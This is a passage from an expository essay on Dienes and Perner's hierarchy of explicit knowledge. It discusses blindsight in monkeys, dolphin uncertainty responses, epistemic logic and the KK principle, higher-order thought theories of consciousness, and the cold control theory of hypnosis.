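Nichols and Uller, two other commentators, looked for an animal that can represent an attitude but not factuality. They used Cowey and Stoerig's (1995) experiments on macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. People with such damage often say they see nothing in the affected part of the visual field, yet can point to lights there surprisingly well when persuaded to guess. This ability is called blindsight.

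Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, describes two tasks the monkeys performed. In the localisation task, a monkey touched a square in the centre of a screen, a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where the light had been. The damaged monkeys were right more than 90% of the time even when the light was on their affected side. In the detection task, some trials had no light, and the monkey then had to touch a large white square that was always visible on its unaffected side. Undamaged monkeys touched the light when there was one and the white square when there wasn't. The damaged monkeys touched the white square even when a light had flashed on their affected side.

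The review *Roots of blindsight* describes this result as showing that monkeys, like people, classify such lights as "unseen". If that is right, the monkeys represent whether they have seen something, and seeing is an attitude. If they also lack explicit factuality, as Nichols and Uller presumed, the finding would contradict the ordering.

Perner and Dienes offered two possible solutions. The first is that the monkeys represent seeing and do have factuality. Their failure to pretend is only weak evidence against this, since autistic children also pretend little and nobody would want to say that these children cannot represent facts as facts. The second is that the monkeys lack factuality and do not represent seeing. A monkey might touch the lights because they are shiny, and the white square when nothing shiny appears. On its affected side, it might detect where a light is and that it is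 something to press, without detecting that it shines. The white square would then mean "nothing shiny", which describes the screen rather than the monkey's own vision.

The philosophers Mole and Kelly gave a different explanation in 2006, as Allen-Hermanson recounts. They pointed out that the detection task has a more complicated rule, because the monkey has to remember what to do when nothing flashes. The heavier load on working memory may narrow attention, so a damaged monkey might miss lights on its affected side that it would have noticed in the localisation task. In the earliest experiments, most of the flashes were also on the unaffected side, which could have drawn attention there, although later experiments distributed them more evenly. If Mole and Kelly are right, the monkeys may have consciously seen the lights in the localisation task and missed them in the detection task.

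Allen-Hermanson agrees that comparing two separate tasks cannot exclude this, but considers it unlikely, partly because the primary visual cortex is an implausible place for a working memory deficit. If the monkeys had blindsight, it is also puzzling that they reliably did not touch lights on the affected side in the detection task, since doing so would still have earned a reward and they had shown in the localisation task that they could. Allen-Hermanson suggests that trying and failing to see the light consciously may suppress blindsight. To settle the matter, he proposes an experiment in which the monkey makes two responses to the same light, one that locates it and one that classifies it. Researchers already do this with human patients, who point to a light and also say that they did not see it.

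Such an experiment could show that a monkey locates a light while classifying the trial as blank, which would answer Mole and Kelly's objection. It would not be enough to answer Perner and Dienes's, because the monkey might still be classifying the screen by whether anything shiny had appeared. This evidence therefore does not undermine the ordering, though largely because it does not establish what the monkeys represent.

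Nichols and Uller made a similar argument about memory. In people, the hippocampus forms memories that declare something to be so, and monkeys also have a hippocampus. Perner and Dienes replied that in animals it seems to store one-off combinations of features for flexible use, and that evolution may have built human declarative memory on this foundation. They accepted that, likewise, if monkeys lack explicit factuality, a visual pathway that makes factuality explicit in people does not do so in monkeys, even if the pathways are otherwise alike. This is possible, but it means that the second way out assumes more than it first appears to. The suggestion that monkeys may represent factuality after all does not require this difference between the species.

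### Dolphins that avoid difficult trials

Mercado and Murray, also commentators, pointed to dolphins, which choose to escape when uncertain. In one experiment, researchers gave a bottlenosed dolphin and human observers a perceptual discrimination task with two answers and a third response that replaced the trial with an easier one. People used the third response sparingly, mainly on the most difficult trials, where they were demonstrably uncertain, and the dolphin behaved almost identically. Mercado and Murray asked whether dolphins might represent their own uncertainty explicitly even if they lack propositional knowledge. This would again mean that the attitude is explicit before the content is.

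Perner and Dienes doubted that the dolphin needs to represent its uncertainty. Uncertainty may have unpleasant physiological effects, and an animal can learn to escape from something unpleasant without representing what it is. A person with low blood sugar may become irritable and leave a meeting without thinking "my blood sugar is low". The similarity between people and the dolphin does not settle whether the dolphin represents its uncertainty, because an accurate thought about uncertainty and a feeling of discomfort would both lead to escape on the hardest trials.

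They proposed a different experiment. Researchers would first train an animal to press different levers for events with different long-run probabilities. For example, it might learn to press one lever after a signal that is followed by food nine times out of ten, and another after a signal that is followed by food half the time. The researchers would then present single events about which the animal has better or worse information, and see whether it uses the same levers for them. If it pressed the "nine in ten" lever when it had good grounds to expect the event and the "half" lever when it did not, its presses would serve as confidence ratings. Perner and Dienes note that researchers use a similar method to find out whether children are aware of being uncertain.

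This design helps because the animal learns what the levers mean in one setting and has to apply them in another. A dolphin that has learned only to escape from discomfort has no reason to choose correctly among several levers. Still, an event that happens half the time might also make an animal uneasy, and the animal could learn to press the "half" lever whenever it feels that way. Successful transfer would then show only that the feeling is the same in both settings.

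Even without that problem, a lever that stands for "nine in ten" might indicate only that the event is likely, which is a judgment about the world and so part of the content. An animal that represents its own knowledge should also treat an event that has certainly happened and one that has certainly not happened as alike in one respect, because it knows the answer in both cases. It would use a lever for "I know whether it happened" in both of these cases but not in uncertain ones, whereas its responses on a lever for "it probably happened" would be at opposite extremes in the two cases.

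## Does knowing a fact bring with it knowing that one knows it?

People who know something can usually say that they know it as soon as someone asks. This seems to cast doubt on the upper steps of Dienes and Perner's scale, because if anyone who represents a fact can immediately represent that they know it, perhaps nobody ever represents only the fact. Logicians have long asked a similar question about idealised knowers, and in some systems they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows that they know it.

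### From "it is a fact" to "I know"

In 1995 the philosopher Robert Gordon described what he called an ascent routine. Someone asked "Do you believe that it is raining?" can answer by looking out of the window, without searching their mind for a belief. If it is raining, they can say "Yes, I believe that it is raining." The same routine leads from "it is a fact that the word is 'butter'" to "I know that the word is 'butter'".

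The step from a fact to the conclusion that one knows it is logically invalid, since there are many facts that nobody knows. It works fairly well in practice because people can start only from something they already take to be a fact. If they do know it, the conclusion is true. But the step includes no check on why they believe it. If Anna is convinced that the word is "butter" only because she is hungry, she will still conclude that she knows it.

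Dienes and Perner had considered whether explicit factuality might be enough for an explicit attitude, because people can infer the attitude from the factuality. The psychologists Philip Zelazo and Douglas Frye objected that this undermined the hierarchy. Perner and Dienes replied that being able to infer something is different from already representing it. For example, someone who knows that a hall has seven rows of eight chairs can work out that it has 56, but may never have done so. Until Anna draws the inference, she can represent "it is a fact that the word is 'butter'" while "I know" stays implicit.

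This is a good reply, because their definition of "explicit" requires an internal state with the right function, and an unused ability is not such a state. The routine also can't supply the idea of knowing, because a child might learn to put "I know that" before every confident statement without distinguishing knowing from guessing, and the extra words would then indicate nothing.

The reply makes the theory harder to test, as Perner and Dienes acknowledged. People who represent a fact without representing that they know it may be difficult to find, because asking them whether they know it prompts them to infer that they do. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence of what the person represented before the question. A sincere "no, I'm guessing" is more informative. An adult who represented the fact as a fact could probably have inferred that they knew it, so the denial suggests that the person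 did not explicitly represent even its factuality.

### Adding "it is a fact" to every belief

Nichols and Uller proposed a rule for the step below: if a system believes a proposition p, such as "this is a cat", it can add "it is a fact that p". With this rule and the ascent routine, a system could get from "this is a cat" to "I know that this is a cat" without learning anything more about the cat.

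Perner and Dienes answered that the rule is useless in some systems and dangerous in others. It is useless in a system that distinguishes only facts from goals, because such a system, like a young infant with a single model of the world, has no use for a fact marker. They suggest that the dorsal visual system, which guides immediate actions such as reaching, may be such a system, if it handles propositions at all.

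The danger arises in a system that can also represent fictions and suppositions, and uses markers to distinguish them from facts. Suppose "there is a wasp in the room" is in someone's mind without any marker. It may be there because they glimpsed a wasp, or because they are half listening to a story. Adding "it is a fact" would be correct if they glimpsed a wasp, but a mistake if the proposition came from the story. Perner and Dienes claim that such unmarked propositions do occur. If perceiving the wasp caused the representation in the proper way, the person knows there is a wasp, but the factuality is implicit.

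The rule is safe only where the fact marker is already in place. A defender of the rule could point out that it applies only to what the system *believes*, which excludes the story. But to apply the rule correctly, the system would need the marker to separate what it believes from what it merely entertains.

### Knowing that one knows in epistemic logic

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, logicians describe a set of possible worlds, each a way things might be, and specify which worlds are accessible from which. The worlds accessible from a given world are the ones an agent there considers possible, because its information does not rule them out. The agent knows p if p is true in all of them. Kp means that the agent knows p, and KKp means that it knows that it knows p.

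Under the principle Kp → KKp, whoever knows p also knows that they know it. Logicians call this positive introspection or axiom 4, and philosophers call it the KK principle. It corresponds to the transitivity of accessibility, which means that if world b is accessible from a, and c from b, then c is accessible from a.

To see why, suppose that the agent knows p at a, so p is true at every world accessible from a. For KKp to hold at a, the agent must also know p at every world b accessible from a, which requires p to be true at every world c accessible from any such b. Transitivity makes each c accessible from a as well, so p is true there. Without transitivity, p could be false at a world c that the agent can rule out at a but not at b. The agent would then know p at a without knowing that it knows p.

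This proof does not concern internal states, so it applies even to a smoke alarm that works perfectly. Two worlds count as indistinguishable for the alarm if it is in the same state in both. There is smoke in every world where the alarm sounds, so when it sounds, it "knows" that there is smoke. It also sounds in every world it cannot distinguish from the actual one, so it "knows" in those worlds too. It therefore "knows that it knows", and so on without end, although it has only two states and neither has the function of indicating knowledge.

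*Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024) quotes a 1986 passage in which the computer scientists Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call knowledge in this logic "external". A designer can use it to reason about a system, but the system itself cannot use it to answer questions. KKp in this sense is therefore no reason to think that the agent represents its own knowledge.

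### Adding awareness to the logic

On the possible-worlds account, an agent also knows too much. If p is true in every accessible world, then everything that follows logically from p is true in those worlds too, so the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka noticed this problem in 1962 and named it logical omniscience. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern responded by separating implicit from explicit knowledge.

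Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, set out how this logic works. Each world comes with a set of sentences of which the agent is aware, and Ap means that p is in the set. Kp now stands for implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, Xp, requires both:

Xp = Kp ∧ Ap

The set can contain any sentences, so awareness can mean different things, such as being familiar with the terms in p or being able to compute within a given time whether p is true.

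An agent that explicitly knows p need not explicitly know that it does. Applying the definition to Xp itself gives XXp = K(Xp) ∧ A(Xp). Since Xp consists of Kp and Ap, this becomes:

XXp = KKp ∧ KAp ∧ A(Xp)

Xp yields each part of this only with a further assumption:

- Kp yields KKp if accessibility is transitive.
- Ap yields KAp if the agent knows what it is aware of, which means that its awareness set is the same in every world it considers possible.
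- Ap yields A(Xp) if being aware of p brings with it being aware of Xp.

A model with two worlds shows what happens without the last assumption. Suppose Anna has read the word "butter" but does not know whether it is raining. Let p be the sentence "the word is 'butter'". In both worlds, p is true and is the only sentence in Anna's awareness set. It is raining in only one of the worlds, and each world is accessible from itself and from the other.

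Anna knows p and is aware of it, so Xp is true in both worlds. Accessibility is transitive and her awareness does not vary between worlds, so she also knows Xp implicitly. But Xp is not in her awareness set, so XXp is false. She explicitly knows that the word is "butter" without explicitly knowing that she knows it. This is the logic's closest counterpart to attitude-implicit knowledge.

If an experimenter asks Anna whether she knows what the word is, the question may add Xp to her awareness set in both worlds. If it does, XXp becomes true, although she has learned nothing new about the word. The ascent routine causes the same difficulty for psychologists. Belardinelli and Schipper describe this difficulty in an imaginary dinner conversation, where a computer scientist suggests testing for implicit knowledge by making the system aware of a proposition and then asking about it. An economist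 objects that this would test only explicit knowledge and would destroy the implicit knowledge it was meant to detect.

The assumption that people know what they are aware of also matters. Suppose Anna is aware of both p and Xp if it is raining, and of neither if it is dry. If it is raining, she explicitly knows p. But she cannot rule out the dry world, where she does not explicitly know p, so she does not know that she explicitly knows it. This case would be odd if awareness meant having a sentence in mind. It makes more sense if awareness means being able to work out an answer within a minute, since people are often unsure what they could work out.

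Many models in economics nevertheless guarantee the step from Xp to XXp. In these models, an agent is aware of a sentence if and only if it is aware of every basic proposition in it. The only basic proposition in Xp is p, so an agent that is aware of p is automatically aware of Xp, XXp and so on. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* uses the term "propositionally determined" for models that combine this assumption with known awareness. Belardinelli and Schipper explain that economists build introspection into their models of unawareness so that they can study the effects of unawareness separately from those of mistakes in processing information. This simplification is sensible, but it is not evidence that a person who thinks of a fact also thinks of their own knowledge of it.

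Awareness also limits knowledge of one's own ignorance. In the models of *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), an agent that is aware of p but does not explicitly know it explicitly knows that it does not. If the agent is unaware of p, it cannot explicitly know that it is, because it would have to be aware of p. It may still know that there is *something* it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist, knowing that the specialist will be aware of useful things but not knowing what they are.

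### Two meanings of "implicit"

The logicians use "implicit" differently from Dienes and Perner, although Anna's case may suggest otherwise. The computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced the word to this part of logic in 1984. In his sense, an agent implicitly believes whatever follows logically from what it explicitly believes. Fagin and Halpern's implicit knowledge likewise includes all the logical consequences of what the agent implicitly knows. Someone who knows Peano's axioms would therefore implicitly know every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

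Perner and Dienes draw the opposite conclusion from the same example, because they count something as implicit only if it must already be true for a representation to be the knowledge it is. In the naming game, the answer "cat" can be knowledge about an animal without the player deducing that *this* animal is the cat.

The two kinds of implicit knowledge also differ in their effects. An undiscovered theorem doesn't influence what anyone does, but the animal causes the player's answer. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, everything explicitly known is also implicitly known, because Xp includes Kp, whereas for Dienes and Perner a given representation makes each element of a fact either explicit or implicit, but not both.

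In both senses of "implicit", Anna implicitly knows that she knows the word, but for different reasons. In the logic, her information rules out every world in which she does not know it. On Dienes and Perner's account, her representation functions as knowledge, but none of her states indicates that it does.

They also differ over what would make this explicit. In the logic, Anna only has to become aware of the sentence "I explicitly know that the word is 'butter'". *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* objects to this definition of explicitness, using another example from arithmetic. Someone who accepts the axioms may understand a theorem and still be trying to work out whether it is provable. They are aware of the theorem and it follows from the axioms, so by the definition they explicitly believe it, even though they are unsure whether it is true.

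The objection applies equally to knowledge of one's own knowledge. Suppose Anna saw the word only faintly and wonders whether she knows it or is guessing. If she does know it, and the first two assumptions hold, then wondering whether she knows it is enough for XXp. But she has not taken "I know it" as true, so on Dienes and Perner's account her knowledge is not yet fully explicit. Fagin and Halpern's logic can avoid this result if awareness means being able to compute the answer. The third assumption is then harder to defend, because a person might be able to work out p without being able to work out whether they know it.

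*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) develops a logic in which explicit knowledge requires more than implicit knowledge and awareness. Positive introspection still holds for explicit knowledge because the semantics uses an equivalence relation, which is always transitive. This improves the account of explicit knowledge, but knowing that one knows again follows from how the logic defines knowledge.

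### Williamson's argument against the KK principle

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that even a perfect reasoner can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. His example is Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight and is looking at a distant tree. Suppose that the tree is 600 inches tall. Magoo cannot tell its height to the nearest inch, but he can see that it is not 10 inches tall. Suppose also that he understands the limits of his eyesight and draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows. If the KK principle is true, he can reason as follows:

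1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 10 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He knows that his eyesight is too poor to separate neighbouring heights. So he knows that if the tree is 11 inches tall, he does not know that it is not 10. In other words, if he does know that it is not 10, then it is not 11.
4. From 2 and 3, he concludes, and so knows, that the tree is not 11 inches tall.

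He can then repeat the reasoning for 12 inches, 13 inches and so on. After 590 rounds, the reasoning implies that he knows the tree is not 600 inches tall. But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, and Williamson rejects the KK principle.

In terms of possible worlds, the accessibility relation for Magoo's knowledge is not transitive. Let each world be a height, and let two heights be accessible from each other if they differ by at most an inch, which makes them too similar for Magoo to tell apart. If the tree is 600 inches tall, he can rule out 602 but not 601, so he knows that it is not 602 inches tall. If it were 601 inches tall, he could not rule out 602 and would lack this knowledge. Since he cannot rule out 601, he does not know that he knows the tree is not 602 inches tall. Each further "he knows that"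 requires another inch of margin. The smoke alarm did not have this problem because its accessibility relation was being in the same state, which is transitive.

Anna, in the two-world model, has no thought about her own knowledge, but Magoo may well think "I know that the tree is not 602 inches tall". That thought would be true, but he is too close to the limit of his eyesight for it to be knowledge. Dienes and Perner's definition of the last step of their scale requires a system to represent that it knows, but not to *know* that it knows. Magoo's knowledge could therefore be fully explicit even if Williamson is right.

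*Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) defends the KK principle by claiming that the argument's key premise, in step 3, is ambiguous. Magoo's poor eyesight limits what he can know by looking, but not obviously what he can know by looking and then reasoning. Once he has inferred that the tree is not a certain height, his knowledge no longer comes from his eyes alone. To go on, he would need to know that whenever he knows *by any means* that the tree is not a given height, it is not an inch taller either. Facts about his eyesight do not support that claim. Without it, the reasoning could take him an inch beyond what he can see, but not all the way to 600 inches.

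Williamson's supporters can answer that inference should not make a rough estimate more exact. If Magoo's conclusion would have been false had the tree been an inch taller, he was lucky to be right, whether he reached it by looking or by reasoning. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires this margin for error, and accept that a person judging by eye might know that a tree 13.793 metres tall is not 13.792 metres tall. The appeal to inference seems to show that the limits of Magoo's eyesight alone cannot refute the KK principle, but it gives no independent reason to believe the principle.

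## Is knowledge conscious when one represents that one has it?

At the last step of Dienes and Perner's scale, a person represents "I see that the word is 'butter'". Some philosophers think that a representation much like this one is what makes a mental state conscious. According to higher-order thought theory, a state such as seeing or knowing is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. If this theory is right, attitude-implicit knowledge is unconscious, and fully explicit knowledge is conscious as long as it meets one further condition.

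### A thought about one's own state

The philosopher David Rosenthal begins by observing that it would be bizarre to say that someone consciously sees a word but is in no way conscious of seeing it. Patients with blindsight in some sense see the lights they point to but, on Rosenthal's account, they lack awareness of seeing them.

People become conscious of things by perceiving them or by thinking about them, and Rosenthal argues that they become conscious of their mental states by thinking. When Anna sees the word "butter", her seeing is a first-order state, which is about the word. If she also has the second-order thought "I see that the word is 'butter'", she sees the word consciously. This second-order thought does not have to be conscious, so the theory does not require an endless series of thoughts. The second-order thought becomes conscious only if Anna has a third-order thought about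 it, for example when she reflects on the fact that she is seeing.

Dienes and Perner find strong evidence for the theory in what people can say about their own knowledge. Someone who is conscious that the word is "butter" can normally say whether they saw it or heard it. We would expect this if, as Dienes and Perner suggest, the same mechanism produces second-order and third-order thoughts.

Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, requires only that the state be available for higher-order thoughts. On this version, Anna can consciously see the word while thinking only about butter, as long as she could then think about seeing it.

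Fully explicit knowledge matches Rosenthal's version better, because an attitude that Anna could infer but has not yet represented is still implicit on the scale. On Carruthers's version, her seeing might already be conscious at that point. Dienes and Perner refer to both philosophers but rely mainly on Rosenthal.

Both versions may seem to demand too much of young children and animals. The philosopher John Searle argued that when adults see an event, they experience it as causing their visual experience. Young children cannot yet separate experience from reality in this way, so if conscious seeing required this ability, they would not consciously see anything. Dienes and Perner reply that a child or an animal needs only a more primitive concept of seeing. This makes the theory less demanding, but they do not say how primitive the concept can be before it stops being a concept of seeing.

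### Why the thought must not seem inferred

Suppose an experimenter flashes "butter" too briefly for Anna to notice and asks her to guess the word. She thinks, "I didn't see anything, but 'butter' comes to mind easily, so I must have seen it." Her thought that she saw the word is true, but it would be odd to say that she consciously saw it. Rosenthal therefore counts a state as conscious only if the person affirms in thought that she is in it, and this thought doesn't seem to her to come from an inference. Anna is directly aware that she is guessing, so her guess is conscious but her seeing is not.

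The condition also covers more ordinary cases. A driver swerves, wonders why, and concludes "I must have seen that truck." An experimenter tells a patient with blindsight that their answers are consistently right, and the patient concludes that they must be seeing. Dienes and Perner hold that the seeing remains unconscious in both cases, so they describe full explicitness as *almost* what conscious knowledge requires.

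Inferring that one knows something prevents the knowledge from being conscious only if one is conscious of the inference. Suppose that someone names the capital of a country and the answer comes quickly. If they notice the speed and conclude that they must have known the answer, their knowledge was unconscious. If they make the same inference unconsciously and simply feel sure, it was conscious. Whether a state is conscious therefore depends on how a thought about it seemed to arise. This is surprising, but it fits the difference between feeling sure of an answer and working out afterwards that one must have known it.

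One might object that people can often give reasons for thinking that they know something, such as remembering who told them, and that this should not make their knowledge unconscious. Dienes and Perner answer by distinguishing knowing, which is a disposition, from thinking with conviction, which is a momentary state. A person's reasons justify the claim to *know*. When the state of thinking with conviction is conscious, the person is directly aware of it without relying on those reasons.

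### Verbal report

A person who thinks "I see that the word is 'butter'" can confidently report seeing it, which is why report is a useful sign of conscious knowledge. But saying the right word is not enough to show that someone consciously saw it. The commentators Tzelgov, Ganor and Yehene argued that people are conscious of a briefly flashed word if they can name it more often than chance. Perner and Dienes agreed that these people are conscious of the word when they answer, but only as a guess. In their view, the instruction to name a word led people to think of it after they had perceived it, without thinking that they had *seen* it.

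People can also be conscious of more than they can describe. Someone looking at an apple may experience a precise shade of red that they have no concept for. On Dienes and Perner's account, the shade itself becomes part of the higher-order thought. Failing to describe something is therefore weaker evidence that it is unconscious than sincerely denying having seen it.

### Voluntary control

To use knowledge voluntarily, a person has to represent the action as intended rather than as already the case. Dienes and Perner conclude that a voluntary action involves a higher-order thought about intending it. This would explain why people tend to be conscious of what they do voluntarily. But some kinds of control require less than a higher-order thought.

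In 1986 the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice distinguished two levels of control. At the lower level, called contention scheduling, learned routines compete and the most active one controls behaviour. A routine becomes more active when the situation matches its triggering conditions, and it inhibits incompatible routines. At the upper level, a supervisory attentional system forms intentions and uses them to strengthen or weaken particular routines. A driver who always turns right at the traffic lights to go home needs the supervisory system to turn left for the supermarket. If the driver's mind wanders, they turn right out of habit.

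Perner connected these levels with the scale of explicitness. At the lower level, a routine runs because it is the most active, and its degree of activity does not represent anything. At the upper level, a routine runs because it fits the content of an intention, such as "if I reach the lights, turn left". A driver with this intention must represent reaching the lights as a possibility and the turn as something still to be done, so the upper level requires explicit factuality.

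An experiment by Debner and Jacoby (1994) illustrates the difference. They flashed a word, then showed people the beginning of a word and asked them to complete it with anything *except* the flashed word. When the word stayed on the screen long enough, people used it less often than if it had not been flashed, but when the flash was very short, they used it more often. Dienes and Perner explain that the short flash still activated the routine for producing the word, but people who had not consciously seen the word could not form an intention to avoid it.

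On this account, voluntary control requires consciousness, but people are also conscious of much that they do not control. Memories come to mind uninvited, and people take in the meaning of words that they are trying to ignore. When commentators raised such cases, Perner and Dienes replied that voluntary retrieval needs a fully explicit representation, but that such a representation can also arise involuntarily. They had not anticipated a further case, in which some people with schizophrenia represent themselves as observers of their own actions and not as the agent. These people are conscious of their actions but experience them as involuntary.

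### How much depends on higher-order thought theory?

In their commentary *What's really doing the work here?* (1999), O'Brien and Opie thought that Dienes and Perner's strategy was broadly correct but relied heavily on higher-order thought theory. In their view, this made the account less plausible and less useful.

Perner and Dienes replied that higher-order thought theory links consciousness only to representing the attitude explicitly. The hierarchy explains why consciousness also tends to go with voluntary control, hypothetical reasoning and success on some kinds of test. Perner and Dienes regard whether to call guesses conscious as almost a matter of terminology, because either way, people in some experiments acquire knowledge without representing that they have it.

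This is a good defence of the steps up to factuality, which Dienes and Perner define without mentioning consciousness. It is less convincing for voluntary control, since they also use a higher-order thought to say what makes an action voluntary.

Zelazo and Frye doubted the theory for a different reason. Perner and Dienes had said they could think of no one who was conscious of a fact but unable to specify the mental state involved, such as seeing or remembering. Zelazo and Frye found this almost tautological, yet they were not persuaded that being conscious of a fact requires a second-order thought. These positions are consistent, though Perner and Dienes seem to have thought otherwise, because people can be able to specify a mental state without actually having a thought about it. Carruthers's version explains why they can specify the state without requiring them to have that thought.

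In a separate commentary, *Higher order thinking*, Perner and Dienes criticised O'Brien and Opie's own theory, which explains consciousness by stable patterns of activity in a neural network. They objected that the theory implies too many things are conscious, and suggested that adding higher-order thoughts would make it more plausible.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any theory of this type can explain phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to have an experience), a controversy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes as deep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* discusses the disputed claim that higher-order thoughts require activity in the prefrontal cortex. If they do, and people can have conscious experiences without such activity, that would damage the theory.

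A 2025 study in *Nature* by the Cogitate Consortium bears on this dispute. It tested global workspace theory and integrated information theory, and did not directly test higher-order thought theory. But it found that prefrontal activity reflected only some aspects of what people consciously saw. This is a problem for Dienes and Perner's version of higher-order thought theory if higher-order thoughts occur in the prefrontal cortex, because on their account these thoughts must contain every detail a person is conscious of. The finding does not affect a version that locates the thoughts elsewhere.

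### Hypnosis and misrepresented intentions

The hierarchy implies that if the supervisory system requires only explicit factuality, people should sometimes be able to overcome a strong habit without being conscious of intending to. Perner at first thought this so unlikely that he suggested rethinking the framework. He and Dienes later argued that people do this under hypnosis.

Dienes and Perner proposed the cold control theory of hypnosis in *Executive control without conscious awareness* (2007). When a person responds to the suggestion that their arm is rising, they intend to raise it but have no accurate higher-order thought about intending to, so the arm seems to rise by itself. The name is a pun on "HOT", the usual abbreviation for higher-order thought. In *Is hypnotic responding the strategic relinquishment of metacognition?*, Dienes defines the response as an intentional act accompanied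 by inaccurate thoughts that one is not intending it, which means the person represents their attitude to the act incorrectly.

Some responses to hypnosis do seem to need the supervisory system. After a suggestion to forget the number 4, a person may count the fingers of one hand as "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" and be unable to explain the extra finger. Something must be suppressing the habit of saying "4". In another experiment, highly suggestible people who had been told to forget certain words produced them less often than normal in a word-association test.

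Dienes and Perner also use the theory to explain why some suggestions are harder to respond to than others. About 80% of people respond to simple suggestions of movement, such as a hand becoming heavy. About 50% taste something sweet or sour when told to, but only about 10% hear a voice. Dienes and Perner propose that less suggestible people can avoid only the third-order thought "I am aware that I am intending this". They still have the second-order thought "I am intending to lower my arm", which does not stop the arm from going down. But when the suggestion is to forget the number four, the second-order thought "I am intending not to say four" makes a person think of four, so only people who can avoid this thought too can forget the number.

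Effort may also matter. In one sample, 51% responded to a suggestion that their hand was sinking and 23% to a suggestion that it was rising. Dienes and Perner already knew these percentages, so they are better evidence that the theory can accommodate the differences than that it is correct.

In an alternative that Dienes and Perner call "empty heat", a person has the higher-order thought without the state it is about. For example, someone might think they are seeing colour without having any perception or image of colour. A brain-imaging study by Kosslyn and colleagues (2000) counts against this explanation for one hallucination. When highly suggestible people hallucinated colour in a grey pattern, visual areas on both sides of the brain became active, and other studies found activity in these areas even for things people did not consciously see. However, deliberately imagining the colour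 activated the left side less than hallucinating it did, which is a problem for cold control too. Dienes and Perner suspect that the instructions discouraged people from imagining the colour as vividly.

#### Can suggestion do more than deliberate effort?

If a hypnotic response differs from a deliberate one only in what people think about their intentions, hypnosis should not give them any new abilities. Results from the Stroop task seemed to contradict this. In this task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower if the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. In 2002 Raz and colleagues found that highly suggestible people could greatly reduce or eliminate this effect after a suggestion that the words were meaningless. But the study compared their performance after the suggestion with their ordinary performance, and nobody had asked them to imagine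 deliberately that the words were meaningless.

In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues made this comparison with 30 highly suggestible students. Without any suggestion, conflicting colour words slowed the students by 60 milliseconds compared with neutral words. The hypnotic suggestion reduced this delay by 34 milliseconds and deliberate imagination by only 9, although the students expected both to work about equally well. The data were about four times as likely if suggestion worked better as they were if the two worked equally well, which is moderate evidence against cold control theory.

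The researchers then repeated the comparison in a preregistered experiment, setting out their predictions and analysis in advance. This time, the evidence favoured an equal reduction. The participants also felt more in control when they imagined the words as meaningless than when they responded to the suggestion, as the test required. This result deserves more weight than the pilot's, because the pilot was not preregistered and had no strict rule for when to stop recruiting.

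The finding removes an important objection to cold control theory, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is true, because any theory on which people respond to hypnosis with ordinary mental strategies would predict the same result. Equal performance also does not show that people had an intention in both conditions, the claim in the theory that matters most for Dienes and Perner's hierarchy.

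#### The rival theory and the frontal lobes

*Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability*, a 2024 review, names cold control and dissociated control as the theories researchers use most to explain experimental data on hypnosis. According to dissociated control theory, which Woody and Bowers proposed in 1994, hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and leaves the lower level in control, so people do not produce hypnotic responses intentionally.

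The two theories led to opposite predictions about disrupting the frontal lobes. In 2007 Dienes and Perner predicted that magnetic stimulation of frontal areas would make people respond less to hypnosis, especially to suggestions that demand a lot of control. Under dissociated control theory, they should respond more. In later experiments, magnetic stimulation and alcohol both increased responses.

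Palfi and colleagues nevertheless count these results in favour of cold control. The stimulation targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which may help people monitor their own mental states, and poorer monitoring would make it easier for them to be wrong about their intentions. This explanation is reasonable, but it reverses the original prediction. Palfi and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation and alcohol may also impair other abilities, so dissociated control theory can explain the results too. They add that a later study failed to replicate the finding that stimulating this area impairs people's awareness of what they see.

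Differences between individuals fit cold control theory somewhat better. Palfi and colleagues report that people who tend to misjudge their own intentions are moderately more hypnotisable. Several studies found that the ability to inhibit responses or sustain attention does not predict hypnotisability.

Dienes and Semmens-Wheeler (2012) describe a case that could distinguish the theories more clearly, in which a person's frontal impairment is so severe that they sometimes fail at an action they are deliberately trying to perform. If cold control theory is right, they should fail just as often in response to a hypnotic suggestion to perform it. If dissociated control theory is right, they could still succeed under hypnosis, because the response would not depend on an intention.

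## Do the levels explain findings on perception, memory and young children?

A person who represents only "butter" after the word is flashed cannot report which word was flashed, though "butter" still comes to mind more easily. Psychologists detect this difference with direct tests, which refer to the event ("Which word did I just flash?"), and indirect tests, which do not. In an indirect test, the experimenter might ask for a dairy product and check whether people say "butter" more often than those who saw no flash.

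People often fail a direct test while showing an effect on an indirect one. Dienes and Perner explain that a direct test requires people to represent the event as having the property (predication), whereas an indirect test only requires them to represent the property. The type of test is only a rough guide to the level of knowledge, however, because people with fully explicit knowledge also do well on indirect tests, and people can guess correctly on direct ones.

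### Masked words

In a masked priming experiment, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. People then see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. They recognise "butter" faster after a masked "bread" than after an unrelated word, even if they cannot say what the masked word was. In Dienes and Perner's terms, this effect needs only a state that represents "bread" and nothing more, which makes related words easier to process.

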